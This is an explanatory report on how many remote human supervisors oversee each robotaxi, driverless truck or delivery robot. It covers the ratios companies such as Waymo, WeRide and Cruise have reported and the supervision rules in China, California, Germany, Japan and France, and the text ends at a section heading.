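# How many humans should supervise each autonomous machine: oversight ratios for robotaxis, drones and other AI-driven machines

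## What is an oversight ratio, and what do the supervising humans do?

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and chooses its own movements for long stretches with nobody at the controls. Examples include robotaxis, driverless trucks, delivery drones, crewless ships and some mining and farm vehicles. These machines still depend on people, who often sit in a distant office, watching screens or waiting for a machine to request help. The oversight ratio is the number of machines per human supervisor on duty, so a ratio of 40:1 means one person supervises forty machines.

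The ratio affects what a service costs and how soon a machine in trouble gets help. The number means little unless the reader knows what the supervisors have to do and which machines and people it counts. A person who steers a car over a video link can handle only one car at a time, while a person who answers occasional questions from stopped cars may be able to cover dozens.

### The machine and its limits

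Road vehicles have the most settled vocabulary, much of it from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, sorts driving automation into six levels, from none at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the "dynamic driving task" without a human driver. That task is steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road in real time. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' regulatory text, *Express Terms*, excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destination from the task, so a dispatcher who sends a robotaxi across town is not driving it.

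Every such system has operating limits, which J3016 calls its operational design domain. These may restrict it to certain streets, a range of speeds, daylight or dry weather. When a vehicle reaches those limits, or a sensor fails, it needs a fallback. At Level 3 the fallback can be a person ready to take over. At Levels 4 and 5 the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. California defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. In practice the car pulls over, or stops where it is if there is no room.

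One person can supervise many vehicles largely because of this ability to stop. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as leaving the freeway. Stopping minimises risk but does not remove it, because a car at rest in a fast lane is an obstacle. For that case Waymo, the robotaxi company, has built a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. By February 2026 its staff had used the tool only in training.

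### Five roles at a blocked lane

When a parked delivery van blocks a robotaxi's lane and the only way past is over the centre line, what a human does next depends on their role.

A safety driver sits in the driver's seat. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which uses the term test driver, expects this person to watch the road, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the automated driving system behaves, and to take over immediately when safety requires it. If the robotaxi brakes late for the van, or pulls out in front of an oncoming bus, the safety driver overrides it. There is very little time to do this. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) puts the average time people take to decide to react to danger at about one second.

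In remote driving, a person outside the vehicle steers, brakes or accelerates it in real time. At the blocked lane, the remote driver watches the camera feeds, judges the gap in the traffic, and steers the car round the van with a wheel or joystick. Industry definitions reproduced by the French Ministry for Transportation distinguish "tactical" functions, such as choosing a lane or accepting a gap, which take seconds, from "operational" ones, such as braking for a sudden hazard, which take milliseconds. A remote driver has to perform both while watching a delayed picture, so latency, the delay of the signal between machine and human, matters a good deal. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 mph, a car covers about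 four metres in that time.

Companies differ in whether they allow remote driving. Tesla permits it as a last resort, from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph, to move a car that someone would otherwise have to fetch. Two Chinese operators, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide, employ remote staff who can drive, according to *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026). Waymo, Aurora, Zoox, Nuro, Motional and May Mobility told Markey that their staff do not drive remotely.

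Remote monitoring means watching the machine continuously from outside, with the power to intervene. The monitor may see the van before the car has slowed, and may order a stop. How fast the monitor must react depends on the purpose of the watching, and definitions differ on this. The industry defines remote monitoring only as continual oversight from beyond line of sight. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2023) counts a person who watches the road with a view to "immediate and safety-critical intervention" as a remote driver, even if that person never touches a control. Under the BSI definition, a monitor whose job is to prevent collisions has about a second to react, as a driver does, while one who looks out for stranded cars and flat tyres has minutes. Zoox uses the term even more loosely. Its staff monitor the fleet, but they are not "in the loop" until a robotaxi sends a request.

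Remote assistance starts with that request. The car stops behind the van and sends its camera views, sometimes with a proposed plan. At Motional, another robotaxi developer, the agent may approve the plan or suggest a different path, such as two consecutive lane changes to reach an open outer lane. The automated driving system then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it detects no danger. In a Waymo example, the car held off taking a path that an assistant had suggested because a cyclist was about to enter it. The car therefore makes the final decision. It also keeps precise control of the manoeuvre, which is why the AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, describes the human's part as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle".

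The two ways of passing the van might look identical from the pavement. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, used nearly the same situation to explain J3016. In its example, if the person in the operations centre steers round the obstacle with a joystick, that is remote driving and the vehicle is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle makes the pass on its own, that is remote assistance and the vehicle is Level 4.

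An assistant's answer can take much longer than a driver's reaction. Waymo says the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", during which the car keeps driving or waits. It also reports that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before any human replies. If the design works, a slow reply at the blocked lane delays the passenger and annoys the drivers behind.

Some staff deal mainly with people rather than the car's path. Waymo's Event Response Team, for example, responds to collisions, talks to police and passengers, collects data for regulators and arranges towing. This work may take far longer than answering a request about the car's path. Other companies send staff in person, as Motional can when a vehicle stays stuck.

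### Why some of these people can be shared

A remote driver has to attend to one car the whole time it is moving, so the natural ratio during remote driving is 1:1. One driver might still serve several cars in turn if each needs only a few minutes of driving and can wait, parked, until the driver is free.

Assistance on request occupies a human only while a request is open, so a car that needs one minute of help per hour leaves the assistant free for the other fifty-nine. Waymo therefore does not assign its agents to particular cars. After answering a request, an agent returns to a common pool and takes the next one from any vehicle they are certified to assist. Better software also changes the workload. In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, like the van. By March 2026, after improvements to lane changing and avoidance, the share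 was about 6 per cent. These are shares of requests, so they do not show how often a Motional car needs help, a figure that no company gave Markey.

It is harder for one person to monitor several cars than to assist them, because someone monitoring has to notice the problem. Each additional car is another one to watch, even when nothing goes wrong.

### One fleet, several ratios

An operator might have 1,000 robotaxis, with 600 in service at a given moment and the rest charging, being cleaned or under repair. Twenty people are on duty in the operations centre, and five of them handle only crashes and police. All the ratios below describe this one fleet.

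| What goes into the count | Sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, per person on duty | 1,000 ÷ 20 | 50:1 |
| Vehicles in service, per person on duty | 600 ÷ 20 | 30:1 |
| Vehicles in service, per person answering vehicles' requests | 600 ÷ 15 | 40:1 |
| Whole fleet, per employee | 1,000 ÷ 84 | about 12:1 |
| Vehicles in service, per employee | 600 ÷ 84 | about 7:1 |

The example fleet needs 84 employees because its twenty seats must be staffed day and night. Each seat requires 168 hours of work a week, so with employees working 40 hours each, it takes at least 168/40 = 4.2 workers to fill. This is a minimum because it leaves out holidays, illness, training and breaks. Actual shift patterns change the figure slightly. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, alternating between four days and three days a week, which averages 42 hours and gives exactly four workers per seat before breaks.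 Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours of a shift in the seat. Over five shifts a week, that is 37.5 hours, so each seat would need nearly 4.5 workers and the example fleet about 90.

Strictly, only the ratios per person on duty are oversight ratios. The total number of employees matters for wage costs, but using it makes supervision look several times denser than it is for a passenger waiting for help. Counting the whole fleet makes supervision look sparser than it is, because a charging car rarely needs advice. For safety, the useful figure is the number of vehicles in service per person available to answer them at the busiest hour. If the same twenty people were on duty at four in the morning with 150 cars on the road, the operator's ratio would fall to 7.5:1, and an average over the day would hide the evening peak.

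Published figures seldom come in that useful form. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gave a figure of about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, which compares the whole fleet with all the remote staff, including the Event Response Team. The choice of count would matter even more in a law. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill in Washington, DC, that would let a city department set ratios of remote operators to vehicles. If the limit were 35 vehicles per operator, whether the example fleet complied would depend on which of the counts above the law used.

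### Are the assistants really drivers?

Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, thinks the line between assisting and driving is largely a convenience for the industry. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025), he would call nearly all present-day assistance that involves vehicle motion "driving". *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that what matters is whether the remote person's decision can hurt someone, whether or not that person has a steering wheel. Assistants may have to judge what a traffic signal shows, whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light, or whether a car may enter the opposing lane to get round an obstruction, as in our delivery van example.

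Koopman's main evidence is an incident in San Francisco in January 2024. A remote assistant told a Waymo robotaxi that a red light was green, and the car entered the junction. A moped rider with the right of way fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car; no injuries were reported. A human who chose to enter on red would ordinarily count as the driver and take the blame, so Koopman questions the view that the assistant was not driving.

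The companies answer that their remote staff advise the vehicles rather than control them. Waymo says its service does not rely on remote drivers, that assistants do not continuously watch any vehicle, and that the automated driving system can use or reject what they send. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the human had been looking at an out-of-date picture. Waymo also points to a 2025 audit by the outside certification company TÜV SÜD, which examined, among other things, whether the work met the industry's definition of remote assistance as opposed to remote driving.

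Regulators have mostly adopted the companies' distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. In California, a remote assistant provides "information or advice" so that a trip can continue, while a remote driver performs "part or all of the dynamic driving task" in real time. The California DMV rewrote both definitions to match J3016 after the industry objected to an earlier draft. European Union rules likewise provide for a "remote intervention operator" who "shall not drive".

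Miller, an independent transport writer, defends the arrangement by comparing it to phoning a friend on a quiz show, where the contestant weighs the advice and remains responsible for the answer. Koopman (2026) replies that the comparison fails because a person who asks for help is accountable and a machine cannot be.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Under J3016, the driver is whoever controls the vehicle's motion from moment to moment, so Waymo's and Aurora's assistants do not drive. Koopman's test is whose mistake can cause a crash, and the red-light case shows that an assistant's can. The factual disagreement is over whether the car will refuse bad advice. The claim that it will is most believable for physical obstacles the car can detect for itself, such as the cyclist in the suggested path. It is weaker when the car has requested help interpreting something, because a system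 that is unsure whether a light is red has little basis for overruling a human who calls it green. The other known failure fits the same pattern. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

Koopman's view of reaction time is closer to the companies' than the titles of his essays suggest. He doubts that a remote human can rescue a car from a developing crash. Ten seconds may be enough to take over on an empty road, but in a chaotic scene the human might need 45 seconds or a minute just to understand what is happening. Waymo, too, leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car. How carefully a remote agent must look before answering a query from a car that has already stopped remains in dispute. The oversight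 ratio matters here because Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, and the more cars each agent covers, the greater the pressure to answer quickly.

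## How many machines does each human oversee in practice?

The best-documented figure is Waymo's. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* reports that the company had previously kept such numbers confidential. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey still lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the company's trade secrets, but it also gives both numbers, from which outsiders calculated the ratio.

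Roughly half of the agents work in the Philippines. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that Waymo runs four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. The Event Response Team, which handles crashes and police, works only from the United States. If the agents on duty are divided between the two countries in the same proportion as the workforce, at most about 35 of them could be on that team. That would leave between 35 and 70 people to answer the cars' ordinary requests, a ratio of between 43:1 and 86:1 for that work.

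### Miles and rides per agent-hour

Waymo also gave its weekly traffic, which was over four million miles and over 400,000 rides. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours a week. Dividing the traffic by those hours gives:

- 4,000,000 ÷ 11,760 = about 340 miles per agent-hour
- 400,000 ÷ 11,760 = about 34 rides per agent-hour

Miles and rides per agent-hour are more informative than the number of vehicles per agent, which includes parked cars. If Waymo bought another 3,000 cars and left them in a depot, its ratio would double to 86:1, but its miles and rides per agent-hour would not change.

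The mileage also gives a rough idea of how many moving cars each agent covers. Driving 340 miles in an hour takes 17 cars at an average speed of 20 mph, or 23 at 15 mph. Waymo did not give an average speed, so both speeds are assumptions, but they suggest that the average agent covered about twenty moving cars, roughly half of what 43:1 implies. That is still an average over the whole week. Waymo forecasts requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but it has not published the breakdown.

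The 43:1 ratio also applies only to February 2026, when Waymo served six cities. By 1 September it operated in 13 metropolitan areas and did not disclose its exact fleet size, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. In September it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, close to its total for all cities in February, according to state data compiled for Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Divided among 70 agents, the California rides would come to about 30 an hour each, not counting rides in other states. Waymo has probably added agents since February.

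Hubbard also found that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. An empty car can get stuck behind a delivery van as easily as a full one, so counting only rides would understate the agents' work. A long, easy freeway drive adds many miles and perhaps no requests, so miles alone can overstate the work, and it helps to have both figures.

### WeRide and Pony AI

The Chinese operators talk about the ratio more freely, mostly to investors. WeRide (2026) reported on its results call of 23 March 2026 that its ratio had gone from 10:1 in 2024 to 40:1. It gave the figure when describing its Chinese operations, which had more than 800 commercial and test robotaxis. WeRide did not explain whether the ratio covers all of these or only the ones in service, or whether 40 is a typical load or a maximum. It also runs nearly 1,000 driverless buses, vans and street sweepers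 worldwide, but the announcement gives no basis for applying the 40:1 ratio to them.

WeRide and Waymo have similar ratios, 40:1 and 43:1, but the work each person does may differ a good deal. WeRide's robotaxis in China average 15 trips a day of about 5 km each, so 40 cars make 600 trips a day. Over 24 hours, that is 25 trips and about 78 passenger miles per assistant-hour. WeRide said it was extending its operating hours, so its cars may run for less than 24 hours a day. Over 16 hours, the same trips would come to about 38 an hour, slightly more than Waymo's 34, and 117 passenger miles. Waymo's 340 miles an hour per agent include empty driving, but if half were empty, that would still leave 170 passenger miles. A WeRide assistant may therefore deal with as many pick-ups and drop-offs as a Waymo agent, over a much shorter distance. Neither company publishes where its cars get stuck, which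 would determine whose job is harder.

WeRide's ratio also varies by location. In Saudi Arabia the company has one remote operator for every three cars, according to Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish electronics magazine. The magazine took the figure from an industry newsletter, so it is second-hand and warrants some caution. It is also unclear what the remote operators added, because in December 2025 each of WeRide's robotaxis in Riyadh still had a vehicle operator on board (Awan, 2025). If that was still true in the spring, the service used four people for every three cars, and the remote operators were a back-up to the safety drivers. If the safety drivers had gone by then, the remote operators were the main human supervision. Either way, WeRide's ratios differed by more than a factor of ten between locations even though the technology was much the same, which suggests that local permission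 and experience matter as much as the software.

Elektroniktidningen puts Pony AI, another Chinese robotaxi company, at 20:1. Pony AI has described twenty as the most vehicles one assistant covers, and in 2025 it aimed to reach 30:1 by the end of the year. In August 2026, when it had about 2,000 robotaxis, Pony AI (2026), in its *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, reported that its vehicle-to-staff ratio had "improved significantly". The chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, gave no figure and was referring to remote assistants and ground staff together. Ground staff charge and service the cars, and a company can reduce their number by, for instance, having cars find their own charging spots, which Lou described in the same remarks. The combined ratio could therefore improve without any change in the number of cars each remote assistant supervises.

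### Tesla, Zoox and Cruise

Tesla and Zoox gave no ratio when Markey asked for one. Tesla did tell him that its remote operators watch a queue of help requests and that software assigns each operator to a vehicle; they cannot connect to one at will. The operators work in Austin, where the robotaxi service began, and in Palo Alto, which provides backup for Austin. Anyone counting Tesla's supervisors would have to decide whether to treat the Palo Alto staff as on duty.

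Zoox says in its answer that it tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are. When they are too busy, it calls in more of them, moves sessions to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. The company therefore adjusts its ratio during the day, which a single published number would not show. These adjustments may be the most useful safety feature of the arrangement.

More figures are public for Cruise, General Motors' defunct robotaxi subsidiary. In November 2023, a month after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (Mickle, Metz and Lu, 2023) reported that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that workers stepped in to help every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise then said in *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (Kolodny, 2023) that it had one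 remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The two staffing figures are compatible because the first covers all operations workers and the second covers only remote assistants.

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, added that the cars were in a remote assistance session for 2 to 4 per cent of their driving time. This figure makes it possible to estimate assistants' workload from Cruise's ratio, which is not possible with the newer ratios. Fifteen cars at 2 per cent would occupy an assistant for 30 per cent of each hour. Twenty cars at 4 per cent would occupy an assistant for 80 per cent, leaving little slack when two cars need help at once.

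### Trucks, delivery robots and home robots

There are fewer public figures for other machines. Aurora's driverless trucks run day and night with remote specialists in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh. When Markey asked for any internal policy on the ratio of operators to vehicles, Aurora listed policies on training, escalation and loss of connection but gave no ratio. A truck on a long freeway run might need less help per mile than a robotaxi in a city centre, but it might also be in a worse place when it does need help. Aurora's letter gives no basis for estimating either difference.

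Kiwibot ran small food-delivery robots on pavements around the University of California, Berkeley. *Kiwibots win fans at UC Berkeley as they deliver fast food at slow speeds* (Said, 2019) reports that workers in Colombia sent the robots new waypoints every five to ten seconds, and that each worker could handle up to three robots. This keeps a worker busy almost constantly. The same 3:1 ratio was reported for WeRide in Saudi Arabia, but a remote operator there may have had very little to do for most of a shift.

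A home robot can need its own human operator. When 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it offered to have an employee remotely operate the robot for chores it had not yet learned. The ratio is 1:1 during such a session, but the company's overall staffing would depend on how many hours a week customers book, much as a robotaxi company's depends on how often its cars need help.

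None of the figures in the table gives the number of vehicles in service per available assistant at the busiest hour.

| Operator | Date | Ratio | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | February 2026 | about 43:1 | Whole fleet, per remote agent on duty, including the crash team | Derived from Waymo |
| WeRide, China | 2024 | 10:1 | Vehicles per remote assistant; unclear which vehicles | WeRide |
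| WeRide, China | March 2026 | 40:1 | As above | WeRide |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | Spring 2026 | 3:1 | Vehicles per operator, second-hand; cars had safety drivers in December 2025 | Elektroniktidningen |
| Pony AI | Spring 2026 | 20:1 | Vehicles per remote assistant, probably a maximum | Elektroniktidningen |
| Tesla, Zoox, Aurora | February–March 2026 | None given | – | Replies to Markey |
| Cruise | November 2023 | 15:1 to 20:1 | Driverless cars per remote assistant | Kolodny |
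| Kiwibot | 2019 | up to 3:1 | Robots per remote worker | Said |

### How often do the machines ask for help?

Senator Edward J. Markey's letter asked seven companies how many remote assistance sessions they had per mile or per trip, and in what share of those sessions the human changed the vehicle's plan. All seven refused to say, even after follow-up questions from his staff, his office reported on 31 March 2026. Markey then asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

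The companies refused in different ways. Tesla skipped question 1(c) and cited trade secrets later in its letter. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". Nuro raised concerns about security, privacy and commercial secrets. May Mobility argued that its rate changes constantly and that, without a standard way to measure it, comparisons between companies could mislead. Waymo also called the rate a trade secret, and added that the raw number of requests is not "material" to judging its automated driving system.

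The last two objections are partly right. Waymo's cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and most of these lapse before anybody answers. Some of the tasks are trivial, such as checking whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty. A company whose cars request help early and often would look worse on a raw count than one whose cars request it late, but might well be safer. These problems are a reason to publish a better number, such as the requests that humans answer and the minutes they spend on them, but a weak reason to publish none. Waymo already keeps detailed records of requests to plan its shifts, so the cost of collecting the data cannot be the obstacle.

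A ratio doesn't show how busy an overseer is unless we also know how often each machine needs help and how long the help takes. Suppose two fleets each have one remote assistant for every 40 cars, a ratio of 40:1. In the first, each car needs help once every ten hours, for 30 seconds. The assistant gets four requests an hour and spends two minutes on them, so the fleet could safely use fewer people. In the second, each car needs a minute of help every half-hour. That adds up to 80 minutes of work per hour for one person, so the fleet is dangerously understaffed, and the queue grows until cars are standing in the road waiting for an answer.

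Waymo's own figures also leave its agents' workload unclear, because a 43:1 ratio is possible whether its cars ask for help rarely or often. If they asked as often as Cruise's did in 2023, every four to five miles, then 340 miles per agent-hour would produce 68 to 85 requests an hour for each agent, more than one a minute. Waymo's cars may ask far less often because they rarely need people, and the company says its rate per mile has fallen materially. Or they may ask about as often, with most requests resolving themselves and agents dealing with the rest in seconds, which would make the job fast-paced and leave little time to look carefully at each scene.

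Changes in the ratio over time raise the same difficulty. WeRide says it moved from 10 to 40 cars per assistant because its software got better at handling rare situations, which reduces the need for help. If each car now needs a quarter as much human time, assistants are as busy as before. If each car needs half as much, they have twice the work. An investor would welcome either result because the wage cost per car falls by the same amount, but a passenger in a stuck car could wait longer for help if assistants are busier.

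Elektroniktidningen calls the ratio a measure of how mature the technology is, while conceding that WeRide and Waymo drive in different places and that their services differ in many details. Pony AI's chief financial officer, Wang Haojun, argued in remarks carried by the investment platform Longport that the industry should look at the scale of operations and the remote assistance ratio instead of miles per intervention, because with no driver on board there are no interventions left to count. However, a car that stops and requests advice has still needed a human, even if nobody on board can take the wheel, and a company can raise its ratio immediately by putting fewer assistants on duty.

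## What supervision does the law require for vehicles on public roads?

Most laws on driverless vehicles require some human supervision, but few set a ratio of supervisors to vehicles. The table groups the main rules by what they specify.

| What the rule fixes | Main example | Vehicles per human | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number | China's guide for robotaxis with remote safety officers | Up to 3:1 | Trial guidance since 2023; some cities have binding versions |
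| One human per vehicle | California's first testing stage; Germany's remote driving ordinance | 1:1 | In force |
| A responsible person | Germany's technical supervisor | Not fixed | In force since 2021 |
| A result | California's 30-second answer to emergency services | Not fixed | In force since July 2026 |
| A licence | Britain's no-user-in-charge operator | Not fixed | Act passed in 2024; full operation planned for late 2027 |

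A single place can use several of these requirements. California requires a human in every car during early testing and later requires remote staff to answer quickly. Germany has separate rules for people who drive a vehicle remotely and people who only supervise it.

### A number: China's three robotaxis per safety officer

Accounts of Chinese robotaxis often mention a limit of three cars per remote supervisor. It comes from China's Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), which sets staffing by type of vehicle:

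- A bus or coach carries one driver or safety officer.
- A goods vehicle carries a safety officer "in principle".
- A taxi with conditional or high automation carries one safety officer.
- A fully autonomous taxi may use remote safety officers instead, in designated areas and with the city government's approval. There must be at least one officer for every three vehicles.

The rule for fully autonomous taxis allows at most three vehicles per officer, a ratio of 3:1. An operator with 600 robotaxis in service would need 200 officers, compared with 15 at 40:1. However, the guide does not specify whether all the officers have to be on duty at once. If a company could count every officer on its payroll, and each position took about four workers to cover, only 50 of the 200 would be on duty at a time. The ratio of vehicles to officers available to help a stranded passenger would then be 12:1.

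A remote safety officer also has a more demanding job than a Waymo assistant. The guide requires safety officers to be able to take control of the vehicle and handle emergencies, which is closer to remote driving than to giving advice. Because one person can't drive three cars at once, the rule only works if the other two cars can carry on, or stop safely, while the officer deals with the one in trouble.

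Taken literally, the 3:1 ceiling covers none of today's robotaxis, because it applies only to "fully" automated vehicles. The guide takes its categories from a Chinese national standard that broadly parallels the SAE levels, with "highly" automated corresponding to Level 4 and "fully" automated to Level 5. Every robotaxi now in service has operating limits, which a Level 5 car does not, so the guide would require a safety officer in each one. But the guide applies only to vehicles that have product approval and work as ordinary commercial transport. Cities have their own rules for testing, demonstrations and paid pilots, and some of these allow an empty driver's seat.

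*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) is an online guide to these city rules. Its compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative, but it links to the official texts. Shanghai's measures, in force since 30 October 2026, set a default of one remote safety officer per vehicle, but a company can assign up to three vehicles to each officer if the city approves. When a driverless test or demonstration car gets stuck, the company must dispatch staff to it within 15 minutes. Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, has required at least one officer per three vehicles since 25 September. Chongqing's legislation, in force since 1 November, expressly provides for remote safety officers to take over a car through a cloud platform.

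The transport ministry's guide lets local authorities set stricter requirements than its own, as Shanghai has done with its 1:1 default, but has no clause allowing looser ones. A newsletter reposted by Human Progress reports that the 3:1 requirement "has since loosened", but it does not identify a new rule, and the later Shanghai and Jiangmen measures keep the 3:1 figure.

Chinese companies report much higher ratios to investors. WeRide's 40:1 and Pony AI's 20:1 would both break the Shanghai and Jiangmen rules if the companies' remote assistants were the safety officers covered by those rules. Other cities may allow many more cars per person, or the companies may be counting a different job. Until a regulator or a company explains the difference, 3:1 is best read as a limit that some Chinese cities impose rather than a description of how Chinese fleets run.

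GB 44721-2026, China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, is unlikely to settle how many people must supervise each vehicle. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. It requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, according to The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles*. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text but mentions no staffing ratio. The industry ministry's summary, as reported in People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), does not mention one either and deals mainly with testing, driving performance and warnings to users. The standard is addressed to vehicle manufacturers, so it would be an unusual place to limit an operator's staffing.

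A revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law may eventually matter more. The National People's Congress published a draft in August 2026 that has nine articles on automated vehicles, and it was still a draft in late November.

Numerical limits are rare outside China. The nearest American equivalent is a bill in Washington, DC, that would let a city department set ratios of remote operators to vehicles.

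### One human per vehicle

A rule that requires a human in every vehicle sets a supervision ratio of 1:1, though legislators seldom describe it that way. Such rules usually apply for a limited period. In California, a company must test first with a safety driver in the driver's seat and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing stage must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

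These distances are fairly short. Ten cars averaging 20 mph for ten hours a day would cover 50,000 miles in 25 days. Ten trucks averaging 50 mph for ten hours a day would cover 500,000 miles in 100 days, and a truck company can count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states if it files the reports that California requires. Most companies will test for far longer, because they also have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

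A company may also have to return to the 1:1 stage. Under the adopted text from California DMV, a company that wants to extend driverless testing to a new area, a new type of road or a much higher speed must first drive another 25,000 miles there with safety drivers, or 250,000 miles for heavy trucks. After an incident, the department can also restrict a company's testing permit by requiring a test driver or support worker in the vehicle under certain conditions. The company's official ratio could then fall from dozens of cars per human to one, even if nothing changed in its remote operations centre.

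Germany applies the 1:1 principle to remote drivers. Its remote driving ordinance, the Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung, has been in force since 1 December 2025. It treats the person at the remote workstation as the vehicle's driver, with a driver's duties, while they are steering it. The vehicle does not have to be able to drive itself, so it cannot be relied on to take over if the driver looks at another screen.

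The ratio of cars to remote drivers over a working day can still be higher than 1:1. Suppose a remote driver takes a rental car to a customer, who gets in and drives it away. If each delivery takes ten minutes, the remote driver could deliver up to six cars in an hour while driving only one at a time. Remote driving therefore saves labour differently from remote assistance. The company needs no remote driver while the car is parked or someone else is driving it, but it still pays for every minute of remote driving.

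Some American politicians want to make 1:1 supervision permanent for heavy trucks. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in the driver's seat of every self-driving truck over 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters union backed the 2024 bill, citing jobs as well as safety, and said that over 90 per cent of legislators voted for it (Lockridge, 2024, *California Wants Input on Autonomous Truck Regs*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills (Safety+Health, *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*).

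The 2026 regulations instead allowed heavy driverless trucks on California's roads, and the Teamsters promised legal action. If either bill had become law, a company such as Aurora could still have used remote specialists in California, but it would also have had to pay for a person in each cab.

### A responsible person: Germany, Japan and France

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor for every driverless vehicle. The Road Traffic Act defines this supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres for it. The company that keeps the vehicle must ensure that someone performs these tasks. A supplementary 2022 ordinance sets out the supervisor's qualifications.

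The Act describes the approval process closely enough to apply it to a delivery van blocking a lane. Suppose the centre line is solid, so that passing the van would break traffic law. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The vehicle may not cross the line on its own initiative. It puts itself into a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the technical supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them.
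3. The supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre.
4. The vehicle checks the approved manoeuvre. If it would endanger anyone, the vehicle must refuse it and stay in, or return to, a minimal risk condition.

This law codifies remote assistance. A person is responsible for deciding to break an ordinary traffic rule, and the vehicle must avoid hitting anyone while carrying out that decision. Requiring the vehicle to refuse dangerous instructions partly addresses Koopman's concern about bad advice, but it helps little in a case like the misread traffic light.

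German law does not limit how many vehicles one technical supervisor may cover, and it leaves the company to decide how many supervisors it needs. One person can cover several vehicles because the law requires each vehicle to manage the driving task without the supervisor watching it permanently. But some of the supervisor's duties limit how many vehicles one person can cover in practice. When a vehicle signals that its system should be switched off, the supervisor must do so without delay. When a vehicle has put itself into a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take any steps needed for road safety. If two cars with passengers stop at the same moment, a single supervisor will struggle to meet that duty for both.

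If the radio link to the supervisor fails, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. State authorities must also approve the operating area, so they can examine the arrangements locally before a service starts.

Japan also requires operators to appoint a supervisor but sets no ratio of supervisors to vehicles. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 services with permission from the prefecture's public safety commission. The supervisor may be on board or remote. A remote supervisor must make sure that the monitoring equipment is working and stop the service if it is not. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send staff to the scene. The Japanese rule therefore depends more on the monitoring link than Germany's does, and it needs people near the route as well as in the control room.

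France focuses more on the system as a whole. Its rules cover automated transport services on routes or in zones defined in advance, and an approved outside body assesses the safety case before the service opens. Only people authorised for the task may intervene remotely. They can order the vehicle to start, change or stop a manoeuvre, or approve one that it has proposed. None of the three countries' national rules state how many vehicles each person may supervise, so a fleet with three vehicles per person and a fleet with 40 could both comply, provided the people could carry out their duties in time.

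### A result: California's 30 seconds

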